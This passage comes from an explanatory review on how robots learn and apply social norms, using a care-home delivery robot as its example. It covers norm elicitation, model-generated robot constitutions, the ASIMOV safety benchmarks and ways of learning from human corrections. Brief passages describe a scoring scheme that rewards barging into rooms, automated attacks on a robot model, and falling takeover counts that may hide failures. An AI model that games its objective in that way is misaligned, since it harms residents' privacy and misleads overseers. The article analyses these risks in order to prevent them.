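The midpoint is now about 0.29, so the robot leans towards "not permitted" but remains unsure. The width, 0.33, depends only on the number of answers ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Five unanimous answers would have produced the same width, so disagreement affects only the midpoint. The midpoint also depends on the order of the answers. If the single yes had come last, the interval would have been $[0.20, 0.53]$, with a midpoint of 0.36. Engineers can reduce this effect by changing the weights as answers accumulate.

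Sarathy and colleagues ran the full algorithm on survey answers about what people may do in a library and in a boardroom. All the respondents said that talking was permitted in the boardroom, and 42 per cent said it was permitted in the library. A simulated agent that always knew which room it was in ended with the interval $[0.27, 0.64]$ for talking in the library, which contains the true figure. Another agent was unsure of its location near the threshold and counted the evidence it gathered there towards both rooms. The extra evidence gave it a narrower interval, $[0.57, 0.78]$, which excludes the true figure. The delivery robot could make the same mistake, because it decides whether to knock at the boundary between a corridor, where it may pass freely, and a bedroom.

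The data were yes-or-no answers, although Sarathy and colleagues present the method as learning from observation. The same is true of an earlier version in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), which used 30 people's answers about a library and a jogging path. Learning by watching is harder than learning by asking, because a robot that sees a carer walk straight into a room can't tell whether she is allowed to, is breaking the rule, or has heard an alarm.

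People seem to make such inferences by comparing individuals. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models people as assuming that a norm restricts everyone in the same situation, whatever each of them wants. The model predicted people's guesses about norms very well in two scenarios. A robot could reason the same way. If a cleaner, a doctor and a grandchild with different errands all stop at the same closed door, a shared rule explains their behavior better than three separate preferences for staying outside.

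### Rules drawn from language models

A third method starts from what large AI models have already learned about human life. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind put rules of behaviour, written in ordinary language, at the start of a model's prompt. They call such a list a robot constitution, and they had models generate most of the rules.

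The process begins with an ordinary picture from a camera on a robot or a person. One model suggests an edit that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator draws it. The model then writes good, neutral and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would forbid the bad ones. The instructions come with a context, because grasping a chainsaw may be appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. The rules are assembled into constitutions of many lengths.

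The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions that also draws on hospital injury reports. In a typical question, the model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in its context, and the score is how often it agrees with people. Agreement reached 84.3 per cent with the best generated constitution, higher than with no constitution or with human-written ones. Automatic amendments raised agreement under one constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, mostly by making its rules more general. The full collection holds nearly three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 examples, so the evidence about human agreement comes from a small part of it.

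A constitution lets the care-home manager add the missing rule in writing, which she could not do when all the robot's behaviour was in its network's weights. She can write "Knock at residents' doors and wait for an answer, except in an emergency," and any resident can read it. How the robot applies the rule still depends on the network. The written rule also contains less information than the five-part norm, because it expresses force only through words like "must" and "should" and leaves out prevalence.

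Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. Length is also a trade-off. A long, prescriptive constitution holds up better if somebody has tampered with the underlying model than a short, general one, which relies on the model tending to behave well. For a care home, it probably makes sense to let a model draft the rules and then put the draft through something like the Norm Learning Game with the residents.

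The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can apply such knowledge to a particular body and a changing scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which contains 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures paired with a physical limit, such as a maximum load. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best models reached only 74 per cent when they had to judge how an action would change the risk. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

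Models did worst on the pictures, where they had to point to objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits. They broke those limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Extra reasoning time helped all the models, and those that Jindal and colleagues trained on examples of such reasoning outperformed the rest. The figures are for models from September 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, but they show that a model can get a rule right in words and still fail to apply it to a particular gripper.

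Google also tested GR-ER 1.5, a model made for robots, on the benchmark. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that the model got better at recognising injury risks, judging actions and predicting when to intervene, and that reasoning before answering helped it keep to physical limits. Its developers added tests with automated attacks, in which one model tries to provoke unsafe answers from GR-ER 1.5 and another grades the answers. There was also an ASIMOV-Agentic by September 2026. *ARC* (2026), an outside proposal for governing deployed robots, describes it as necessary but insufficient.

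All these tests mostly cover physical harm. Walking in on a resident who is dressing may not injure anyone, so a robot could do well on ASIMOV-2.0 even if it never knocks before entering.

### Settling conflicts between norms

Suppose the robot is delivering lunch and reaches a closed door. It has a norm to knock and wait, but it also has a delivery schedule. The supplier's scoring system assigned points to each, and barging in scored higher than waiting whenever a resident was slow to answer. Malle and colleagues object to putting norms into a reward function this way because time and energy are easy to measure, while the value of politeness is not and can change without warning.

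They propose the reverse: treat efficiency as one more norm, with a mild force such as 0.3, and learn from the community how it compares with the others. The robot then looks for the plan that breaks the fewest and weakest norms. Waiting breaks the efficiency norm, for a penalty of 0.3, and walking in breaks the knocking norm, for a penalty of 0.8, so the robot waits. When an alarm sounds inside, the penalty for waiting is 0.95, so the robot opens the door. The robot receives penalties for violations but no rewards for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not crashing into things.

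A fixed penalty for each broken norm removes the old incentive to barge in on slow residents, but it could leave the robot standing for an hour outside a deaf man's room. The store needs another norm to prevent this, such as fetching a carer after two minutes. Adding penalties together also causes trouble. If letting food go cold and blocking the corridor also carry penalties of 0.3 each, the total for waiting reaches 0.9 and the robot goes in. A strict ranking would prevent several minor norms from outweighing a major one, but then no number of smaller harms could justify breaking the major norm.

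Rankings can also fail. In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot must both obey an order to fetch fuel and protect itself from danger at the fuel pool, and it ends up running in circles around the pool. Malle and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as a force of 0.5, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading off one norm against another.

Explicit norms help however the robot weighs them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when they conflicted. An agent that has only learned which actions to choose can't represent a conflict between norms. If a resident asks the care-home robot why it came in, a robot with explicit norms could answer that responding to the alarm outweighed knocking first, and she could then dispute that weighting.

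### The letter and the spirit

A robot can follow every norm it has stored and still behave badly. For example, a robot that has learned to knock and wait for an answer might count "Just a minute!" as the answer and open the door. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), use "spirit" to mean what is most important to uphold about a norm as circumstances change. They cite a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped in a dropped kerb and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off the crossing. A robot that waits for the lights is obeying a norm, but the point of that norm is to let people cross safely.

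Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot can't learn a community's norms from data on behaviour alone. They mainly criticise inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes people and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. If carers always knock, the program can't determine whether knocking is a duty or merely useful. If nobody ever enters at night, entering may be forbidden, or people may have no reason to go in. Someone who does enter may be breaking a rule unnoticed. A program might imitate all of this accurately and still act wrongly in a new situation. For example, if it had never seen anyone push a stranger in the street, it wouldn't push a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a lorry.

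In their view, ratings from people help a robot learn norms only gradually. They ask whether it would need 100 comparisons, 1,000 or more to learn "wait for your turn", and point out that raters often disagree when every option breaks some norm. The situations in which a norm applies also don't always share a fixed set of features. Shops differ in layout and checkout, yet people know in any shop that they must pay before leaving, even if the clerk has put the till outside.

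They therefore want robots to combine learning from data with common-sense inference using explicit concepts and reasons. A manager could then say "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe," and a cleaning robot could act on that reason without having been trained on that particular spill. In the care home, the reason is that a resident should control who sees her in her room. From that, a robot could infer that "Just a minute!" means it should wait, and that a deaf resident needs a flashing light instead of a knock.

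The argument is persuasive about learning from watched behaviour, though the way people compare individuals suggests that a careful observer can learn more than Arnold and Scheutz allow. It is weaker against language models, which learn from text in which people state their reasons. A good model can probably explain why knocking matters and what "Just a minute!" means. But the ASIMOV-2.0 results show how large the gap between verbal knowledge and safe action can be. Arnold and Scheutz also want reasons that people can inspect and revise, and a fluent explanation may not describe what caused the robot to wait.

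### Seven troubles with following norms

Even a robot that learned a community's norms perfectly could do harm by following them, because norms are what people expect of each other, which is not necessarily good. Critics of norm-compliant robots have identified seven problems, and the three methods handle some of them better than others.

Biased norms come from asking too narrow a group. Suppose a company in western Europe asks its own staff how a robot receptionist should behave, and they say that visitors should uncover their faces indoors. The robot then asks a Muslim woman to remove her veil. Community elicitation can address this if the sample includes the people the robot will meet. Uncertainty intervals can't compensate for leaving people out of the sample, and a generated constitution may carry over the biases of the model that wrote it. But people can read the constitution, so the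 woman or an auditor could point to the line responsible.

Paternalism is a different fault because the people who choose the norms mean well. A manager might decide that the robot will refuse overweight residents a second pudding, even though adults are entitled to choose what they eat. Asking the residents would probably reveal that they disagree, and writing the rule down would let them contest it. Neither method establishes how serious a risk must be to justify overriding someone's choice.

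Letting the residents decide raises the problem of the tyranny of the majority. Suppose 26 of 40 residents would rather the robot slipped in quietly than woke them by knocking, and 14 want the knock. A single rule for the building would fail the 14 every day. The interval method helps because a midpoint near 0.65 shows that the residents are split, which a simple yes would not, and the robot can store a separate context for each bedroom. Separate contexts don't work in the dining room, where everyone shares one robot, and they don't help if the majority wants something cruel. Taylor Olson argues that systems which learn norms only from other people's testimony will learn good ones only if they happen to have good teachers, and wants them to have moral guard rails that don't depend on such evidence. A constitution is a natural place for these.

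Pluralistic ignorance is harder to detect. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American students privately disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they believed their fellow students approved. Carers might all wake residents at six because each thinks the others insist on it. Carers asked what one is "supposed to do here" will then report the six o'clock norm, and the interval will narrow around a rule that nobody wants. A survey can reveal the problem only if it also collects each person's own preference anonymously. A constitution drafted from general knowledge might omit the rule, but only by chance.

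People sometimes keep following a norm out of habit even though they know they should drop it, a pattern critics call a path of least resistance. Staff who sincerely believe in equality may still choose a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female one for a robot that comforts people. A robot trained on their choices would reinforce the habit. The five-part norm is useful here because it represents force and prevalence separately. If people say that a practice should stop but nearly everyone continues it, the gap between the two values is a sign that the robot shouldn't simply copy them. Elicitation can measure both values, and a constitution can state the rule that people endorse.

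Norms also go out of date. In early 2020, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have alarmed people. The interval method adapts if its weights stay fixed. With $p_2 = 0.2$, ten new answers reduce the influence of everything earlier to about 11 per cent. But a robot that adapts this fast may mistake the behaviour of a few rude visitors for a change in the community's norms. A manager can edit a constitution in a minute if she notices that it needs editing. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat such drift as permanent, since members come and go and their values change. They call for methods that detect a mismatch between norms and values and then either refine the norms or influence the members' values, though the second option could easily bring paternalism back.

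Finally, the robot itself can change the norms. Suppose residents get tired of answering knocks and start leaving their doors open so that lunch arrives sooner. After a year, closed doors are rare, new staff have never learned to knock, and people walk in on each other. None of the three methods prevents this, and a robot that keeps learning from the community may make it worse by recording a change it caused as what the community wants. The home could keep a copy of the Starting Norm Base from before the robot came and ask the residents each year which changes since then they chose.

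Arnold and Scheutz respond to such criticism by arguing that people rely on norms even when they change them, and that a robot moving among people can't avoid norms. For example, a delivery robot with no rule about knocking will still either knock or not, and the residents will judge it by what it does.

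## How corrections change what a robot does

A rule in a robot's norm store affects residents only when it changes how the robot moves. In a learning robot, this requires changing either the scores its planning software uses to compare paths or the weights of the network that produces its movements. People can supply the information for such a change in six ways.

| Channel | What a person gives | What the algorithm infers | What changes |
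|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A mark for a whole visit, such as 2 out of 5 | How good visits of that kind are | The policy, at the next retraining |
| Comparison | "This visit was better than that one" | A reward under which the better visit scores higher | The reward function, then the policy |
| Demonstration | A complete visit, by remote control or by guiding the arm | Movements to copy, or the reward behind them | The policy or the reward function |
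| Push | A force on the robot's body during a task | The path the person would have preferred | The cost weights, during the same task |
| Takeover | Control of the robot while it is going wrong | What to do in situations that its own mistakes lead to | The policy, at the next retraining |
| Spoken correction | A sentence such as "Wait outside" | Which step should come next | The current step, and later the layer that chooses steps |

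### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Ratings are the easiest correction for people to give, but they contain the least information. If a carer gives a ten-minute visit 2 out of 5, the rating doesn't show which minutes she disliked. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general-purpose models for robots, gets more out of ratings by putting them in the model's prompt. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people marked recordings of robots at work from 1 to 5 and flagged the stretches that contained mistakes. The network trained on each recording together with its marks, so it learned which movements go with a 5 and which with a 2. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

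To test this on folding T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their recordings, and on all of them. With quality labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings. Without the labels it could decline, so bad recordings are worth keeping if somebody labels them as bad.

People often find it easier to say which of two visits was better than to mark either one. The usual method assumes that they pick the better visit more reliably as the gap in its score $R$ grows:

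$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If carers prefer a visit with a knock nine times in ten, training will push its score about 2.2 points above that of a visit without one, because $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Under the supplier's original scoring, barging in was ahead by 0.1. But a comparison doesn't identify what made a visit better, and the visit with the knock may also have been quieter. *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take products apart, mentions in its survey of the field that some researchers reduce this ambiguity by making the pairs from takeovers. *SimPT* (2026) describes one version, which pairs a failed run with a run in which a person rolled the robot back and corrected it. The two runs share much of their history, so the mistake accounts for more of the difference between them.

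A demonstration gives the most detail and takes the most work. The software can copy the movements or use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward behind them. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines all three types of input in one learned reward, so a carer could demonstrate a visit, push the robot when it got something wrong and then choose between two of its attempts. Earlier ways of combining these inputs needed either advance information about the tasks people might have in mind or a long process of trial and error.

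### Learning from a push

Many robot arms give way like a spring when somebody pushes them and return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, and that a push is therefore evidence that the robot's objective is wrong.

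In their method, the cost of a path is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as how close the path comes to people. The robot plans the cheapest path under its current weights. When a person pushes, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the force, spreads the bend smoothly along it, and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It assumes that people push towards paths they consider better, without wasting effort, and that the right weights are probably close to the current ones. The best estimate of the new weights is then approximately

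$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\Phi(\xi)$ for the features added up along a path $\xi$, and $\alpha$ for how far one push moves the weights. (Bajcsy and colleagues wrote the rule for rewards, with a plus sign.) *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) puts it more plainly: the robot looks for costs that make the corrected path better than the original one but that stay near its previous estimate.

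Suppose the care-home robot crosses the lounge close to the residents' chairs, and a carer pushes it out towards the wall. Its two features are closeness to people and path length, both with a weight of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The push changes the features by $(0.3, 2.8) - (0.8, 2.0) = (-0.5, 0.8)$, so the new weights are

$$(1, 1) - 0.5 \times (-0.5, 0.8) = (1.25, 0.6).$$

| Path | Closeness | Length | Cost with weights (1, 1) | Cost with weights (1.25, 0.6) |
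|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pushed | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.055 |

The pushed path's cost was 0.3 higher than the planned path's and is now 0.145 lower. The rule always shifts the difference in this direction, because the shift from each push is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared feature changes, here $0.5 \times (0.25 + 0.64) = 0.445$. With $\alpha$ below about 0.34, one push would not have made the pushed path's cost lower than the planned path's.

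The robot replans at once, so it keeps its distance for the rest of the trip. The correction also affects other routes, because the robot uses the same weights wherever it plans a path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves closer to one table after a correction and then also moves closer to a second table.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on ten people with technical backgrounds, using a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm started with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, lifted it too high above the table or carried it over a laptop. With the learning rule, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got better paths than with an arm that only gave way when pushed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other arm 1.7, but they didn't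 find the learning arm more predictable. The test conditions were favourable because the experimenters had shown everyone the path they were supposed to teach and had given the arm the features that mattered.

### Learning from takeovers

A robot that copies demonstrations tends to make one mistake after another, because a small steering error puts it somewhere no demonstrator went, where it is more likely to err again. If a carer always drives down the middle of the corridor, her recordings don't show what to do when one wheel is against the skirting board.

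In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot acts by itself, an expert states what she would have done in each situation it got into, and the software adds her answers to all the earlier data and retrains the policy. But people find it hard to name the right motor command for every moment of a recording. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot, takes over when she sees fit and then hands control back. *SimPT* explains that ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask for help when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky, within a fixed limit on interventions.

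ThriftyDAgger could suit a care home, where nobody has time to follow a robot around, because the robot asks for help when it rates a situation as unfamiliar or risky. But a robot that has gone straight through ten thousand bedroom doors without a collision has no reason to rate the next door as either, so it won't ask.

*ALOE* (2026) describes this kind of training. After a few demonstrations, the robot attempts its task while a person watches. In a task with a phone, the person takes over if the robot is about to drop or damage the phone. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the person puts everything back as it was at the failure and shows the robot how to finish. The software stores all the attempts and corrections, including the failures, until the robot has completed a set number of successful runs, such as 50, and then retrains the policy. People intervene often in the early rounds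 and less as the policy improves.

This takes a lot of expert time, and someone has to be with the robot. *HIL-UMI* (2026) proposes collecting corrections without the robot. A person does the task with a hand-held gripper while software compares each movement with what the policy would have done and starts recording when the two differ widely. On a table-clearing task, this gave better results than HG-DAgger and took less time per recorded frame. In a care home, this method might let carers teach the robot how to behave at bedroom doors without it first entering someone's room uninvited.

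### Learning from speech

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) controlled a robot with two layers of software. The upper layer issues short verbal commands based on the scene, and the lower layer turns each command into movement. A person's spoken correction immediately replaces the upper layer's command, and the developers later use such corrections to retrain that layer. On three long tasks for a two-armed robot, retraining raised the success rate by 20 per cent with no other new supervision. Even when a person supplied nearly ideal commands, success was far from perfect and not much higher than with the retrained upper layer. Spoken corrections can change which step the robot takes next, but they can't do much if the lower layer performs that step badly.

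Two years later, Ai and colleagues used speech to teach π0.7 whole new tasks. The robot failed when it was only told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could do the task when a person talked it through with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained an upper layer on the coaching sessions, without anyone having to steer the arms by remote control. On five such tasks, the robot then performed about as well alone as with a live coach. Success rates were often above 90 per cent on tasks from the training data, but between 60 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

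It is unclear how unfamiliar the tasks were. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a different robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues grant that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks the model had never seen. Wording also matters. Engineers raised the success rate on one task just by rephrasing the instructions, according to Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, but a resident who wants the robot out of her room is unlikely to try several phrasings.

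If a robot did the same thing in a given scene throughout its training data, the trained model will also often ignore an instruction to do something else there. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the bin for dishes. Their earlier models had trouble following these instructions, and π0.7 did much better. A robot whose training recordings all show it going straight in may likewise ignore an instruction to "wait outside".

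### Robots trained on their own mistakes

The best-documented recent results come from robots trained with both human takeovers and reinforcement learning. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning from deployment as recently practical at scale, citing Physical Intelligence's RECAP as its example. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced RECAP in *π*0.6*. The method trains a robot on a combination of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert takeovers.

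The robot first attempts a task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Every step costs one point, and a failure costs a large fixed amount. From these estimates the software works out the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went than expected:

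$$A = (\text{points over the next } N \text{ steps}) + V(\text{afterwards}) - V(\text{before})$$

Suppose the value function estimates that a robot is 40 steps from finishing, and ten steps later the estimate has fallen to 20. The advantage is $-10 - 20 + 40 = +10$. If the robot had spilled the coffee and the estimate had risen to 60, the advantage would have been $-10 - 60 + 40 = -30$.

The policy then trains on all the recordings, including the bad ones, and each action carries a short text label marking its advantage as positive or negative. In use, the robot gets the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Amin and colleagues labelled everything an expert did during a takeover as positive, whatever the value function estimated.

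They compared the final policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations:

| Task | Time limit | Result with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% success; 50% more items per hour after two rounds |
| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | More than twice as many per hour; about half the failures; success still below 90% |
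| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice as many per hour; about half the failures; over 90% success |
| Assemble cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many per hour after two rounds |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | 97% success |

The robot made boxes for actual packaging in a factory. Its output fell after the first round of training and rose only after the second, so one round of corrections can leave a robot temporarily worse. The company also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding laundry in a home new to it.

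Takeovers account for only part of the improvement. In the T-shirt experiment, the robots made 300 attempts in each round with no takeovers, and the collar experiment also relied entirely on success labels. For the boxes, each round combined 600 unassisted attempts with 360 that included takeovers. Amin and colleagues regard takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They note that even expert operators can't intervene with consistent quality or improve subtle things such as overall speed.

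Other teams have extended the approach. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) let operators take over a robot's arm and fingers together, and success rates averaged 25 per cent higher than with fine-tuning on existing recordings alone. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, connects a fleet of robots to one central model. As they work, the robots upload their attempts and takeovers and receive updated weights, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. With this setup, HG-DAgger and RECAP often at least doubled their success rates, and robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. In a chain of care homes, a correction made in one home, including a mistaken one, could reach every other home within a minute.

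*BEE* (2026) treats a correction as evidence of what the person wants, so the robot needn't copy it exactly. A separate model predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent people's corrections are in each direction. If operators always lower a gripper to the same height but vary from side to side, the policy stays close to that height but can depart from their sideways movements. The method averaged a success rate of 91.2 per cent, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two rival methods, and needed the fewest interventions on every real-world task.

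A robot may need fewer corrections once it has learned the basics. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, started with a policy that experts had already corrected, then improved it using only the robots' own successful runs. A single model can also learn the skills of several specialist models. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings from RECAP training, and it matched the RECAP specialists on espresso, laundry and boxes, with higher output on varied laundry and boxes.

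All these figures come from the teams that built the systems. Clubic observes that there was no common method for independently checking π0.7's performance, since each team chose its own conditions and criteria for success. It is therefore unwise to rank the systems by their percentages, and more informative to compare the same robot before and after training within each study. Outside developers may soon produce more evidence, because Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a trial service that lets them upload recordings and fine-tune the company's latest models for their own robots.

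### Corrections that don't fit

Suppose the resident pushes the robot back out of her doorway because she is dressing. Its planner has only two features, closeness to people and path length, and neither represents whether she is dressed. The push still changes both features, so the update rule changes both weights. The robot may learn to avoid people in general and then stop too far away for a resident to reach her tea.

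Keeping track of its uncertainty about the weights doesn't help the robot, because it still assumes that one of its possible explanations is right. Andreea Bobu and colleagues explain this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), and add a test of how well the best available explanation accounts for what the person did. The fit is good if a push is an efficient way to change something the robot measures. If somebody pushes hard and no known feature improves much, the fit is poor, and the robot learns less from the push.

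In a simplified version, the software multiplies $\alpha$ by a confidence between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.1, the carer's push in the lounge would have changed the weights from $(1, 1)$ to only $(1.025, 0.96)$. In an earlier study by the same group, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the test significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant pushes without harming learning from relevant ones.

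The test keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still hasn't learned what the correction meant, so it will probably come in again tomorrow. When confidence is low, a sensible design would therefore have the robot ask the resident what was wrong or send the incident to a carer. According to the 2018 study, one correction provides far too little data to work out what the missing feature is. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this problem with a method for diagnosing when features are missing and adding them.

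A vision-language-action model isn't limited to a short list of features, so it could in principle recognize from images whether somebody is dressed. It can still misinterpret a correction in an unfamiliar situation. *SimPT* notes that RECAP's moment-by-moment value estimates are noisy and can produce misleading advantage estimates in situations unlike those in the training data.

### Learning too much from one correction

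The carer in the lounge pushed the robot because she wanted it to give the residents more room. Her push also reduced the weight on path length from 1 to 0.6, although she didn't mean that long routes were fine. The robot will now take longer detours anywhere in the building, for any reason.

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and their remedy is to update only the feature that the person most probably meant to correct. If the robot picks closeness, the weights become $(1.25, 1)$. The planned path then has a cost of 3.0 and the pushed one 3.175, so the carer would have to push three times in all before the path she wanted had the lower cost. The extra pushes seem acceptable if the robot doesn't start wandering. But the robot has to pick the right feature. Path length changed by 0.8 and closeness by only 0.5, so software that chose the feature with the largest raw change would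 pick path length and learn only what she didn't mean to teach.

More evidence also helps a robot interpret corrections. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot interpret a series of pushes together. In its example, two robot arms carrying a bag must avoid some cabinets without squashing the bag. A push that moves one arm clear of a cabinet may squash the bag until a second push moves the other arm, so neither push makes sense alone. BEE's measure of consistency similarly helps large networks, since it makes the policy closely follow only the parts of a correction that people repeat.

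### Forgetting earlier corrections

Training on new recordings changes the same weights that produce older behaviour. A robot that has learned to knock may stop knocking after its supplier trains it to carry soup without spilling.

The simplest protection is to keep the old data and train on it again. RECAP starts each round from the original pre-trained model and trains it on all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift. SOP gives every task an equal share of the training. Within each task, new recordings make up 20 to 80 per cent of the examples, and their share rises when the model does badly on them.

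Giving each task an equal share of the training data keeps large tasks from crowding out small ones, but corrections can still be heavily outnumbered within a task. If 20 of the delivery task's 10,000 recorded stretches are takeovers at bedroom doors, they make up 0.2 per cent of its data. Han and colleagues address this by sampling corrected stretches more often than the rest.

Restarting from the original model also means that a correction lasts only as long as its recording. The recording of the resident's objection shows her half dressed, so the care home has good reason to delete it. If the home deletes it, the next retraining may bring the rude entries back. Re-enacting the correction in an empty room and keeping that recording would be better.

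### When the correction is moral

Amin and colleagues, AgiBot and the other teams corrected robots on skills such as folding, pouring and stacking. Their methods could also teach a robot to knock, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold when the fault is moral.

A failure of skill usually shows in the outcome, such as a crooked box or spilled coffee. But when the robot enters a room unannounced, lunch still arrives, and it arrives early. RECAP's value function counts the steps to success, so it would score going straight in more highly, as the supplier's original scoring did. The people who label the attempts would have to count every unannounced entry as a failure. The collar experiment suggests that this could work, since a stricter definition of success was enough to remove one specific fault. But that took 1,200 attempts, each starting from a position that tended to cause the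 mistake. Residents shouldn't be subjected to that many intrusions, so the robot would have to practise in empty rooms and with willing staff.

Ninety-seven per cent is also a much better result for collars than for bedrooms, because with 40 residents and three visits a day, the robot would still walk in on somebody three or four times daily. Cost weights have a related weakness, because a large enough saving can always outweigh them. With weights of $(1.25, 0.6)$, the robot will accept one more unit of closeness to people if that shortens its path by more than about 2.1 units. This is reasonable for a preference about how much room to give people, but a prohibition should hold however much distance the robot would save by breaking it.

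A robot can't extend a norm to new situations by resemblance, as it often can with a skill. If it has learned to ask before going through a door, it should also ask before going through a curtain round a bed, even though the two look nothing alike. Arnold and Scheutz argued that the robot needs the reason behind the norm to do this. Pushing the robot or taking over its controls doesn't convey that reason. A spoken explanation can, if the software does more with it than work out the robot's next action.

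Assuming that takeovers are always good examples is also riskier. Copying an expert who rescues a falling cup is fairly safe, but if a hurried carer takes over at a bedroom door and drives the robot straight in, RECAP will label her action positive.

Fewer takeovers normally mean that a robot's skill has improved, and *ALOE* and *BEE* report them as a good sign. But residents may also object to rudeness less often because they have given up, or because learning from interruptions has biased the robot towards places where nobody interrupts it. If takeovers at bedroom doors fall from ten a week to none, somebody should ask the residents whether the robot now knocks.

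## Whose correction counts, and when a robot should refuse

Three people correct the care-home robot within an hour. A resident tells it to wait outside her room until she answers the door. A nurse tells it to go straight in, because the resident can't hear a knock and her heart tablets are due. Then a visitor tells it, as a prank, that nobody on the corridor wants lunch. If the robot gave everyone's corrections equal weight and followed the latest one, it would take the meals back to the kitchen.

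### Who may ask for what

Engineers can write authority into a robot as rules. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave their robot two ranks of superior, supervisors and administrators. The robot must do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is on a reserved list, and only an administrator can order something on that list. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) describes a robot that accepts such limits as spoken instructions. Its software stores each command with the speaker's identity, so a user can tell the robot to refuse orders from a man called Rick but keep obeying everyone else, provided the robot can tell when Rick is speaking.

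A person's rank isn't enough to decide whether a robot should obey them. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples of wrong obedience. One robot follows a stranger down the street, though it has no obligation to obey him. Another follows a care-home resident to her room when its job is to stay in the common area. A third rips a board off the neighbour's fence because a contractor asked for one more plank. The resident and the contractor are both entitled to ask the robot for help, but not for help of that kind. Permission therefore has to depend on the place and the type of request as well as the person. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) dealt with place by connecting a planner to software that recognises where the robot is, so that the planner applies the norms of that place.

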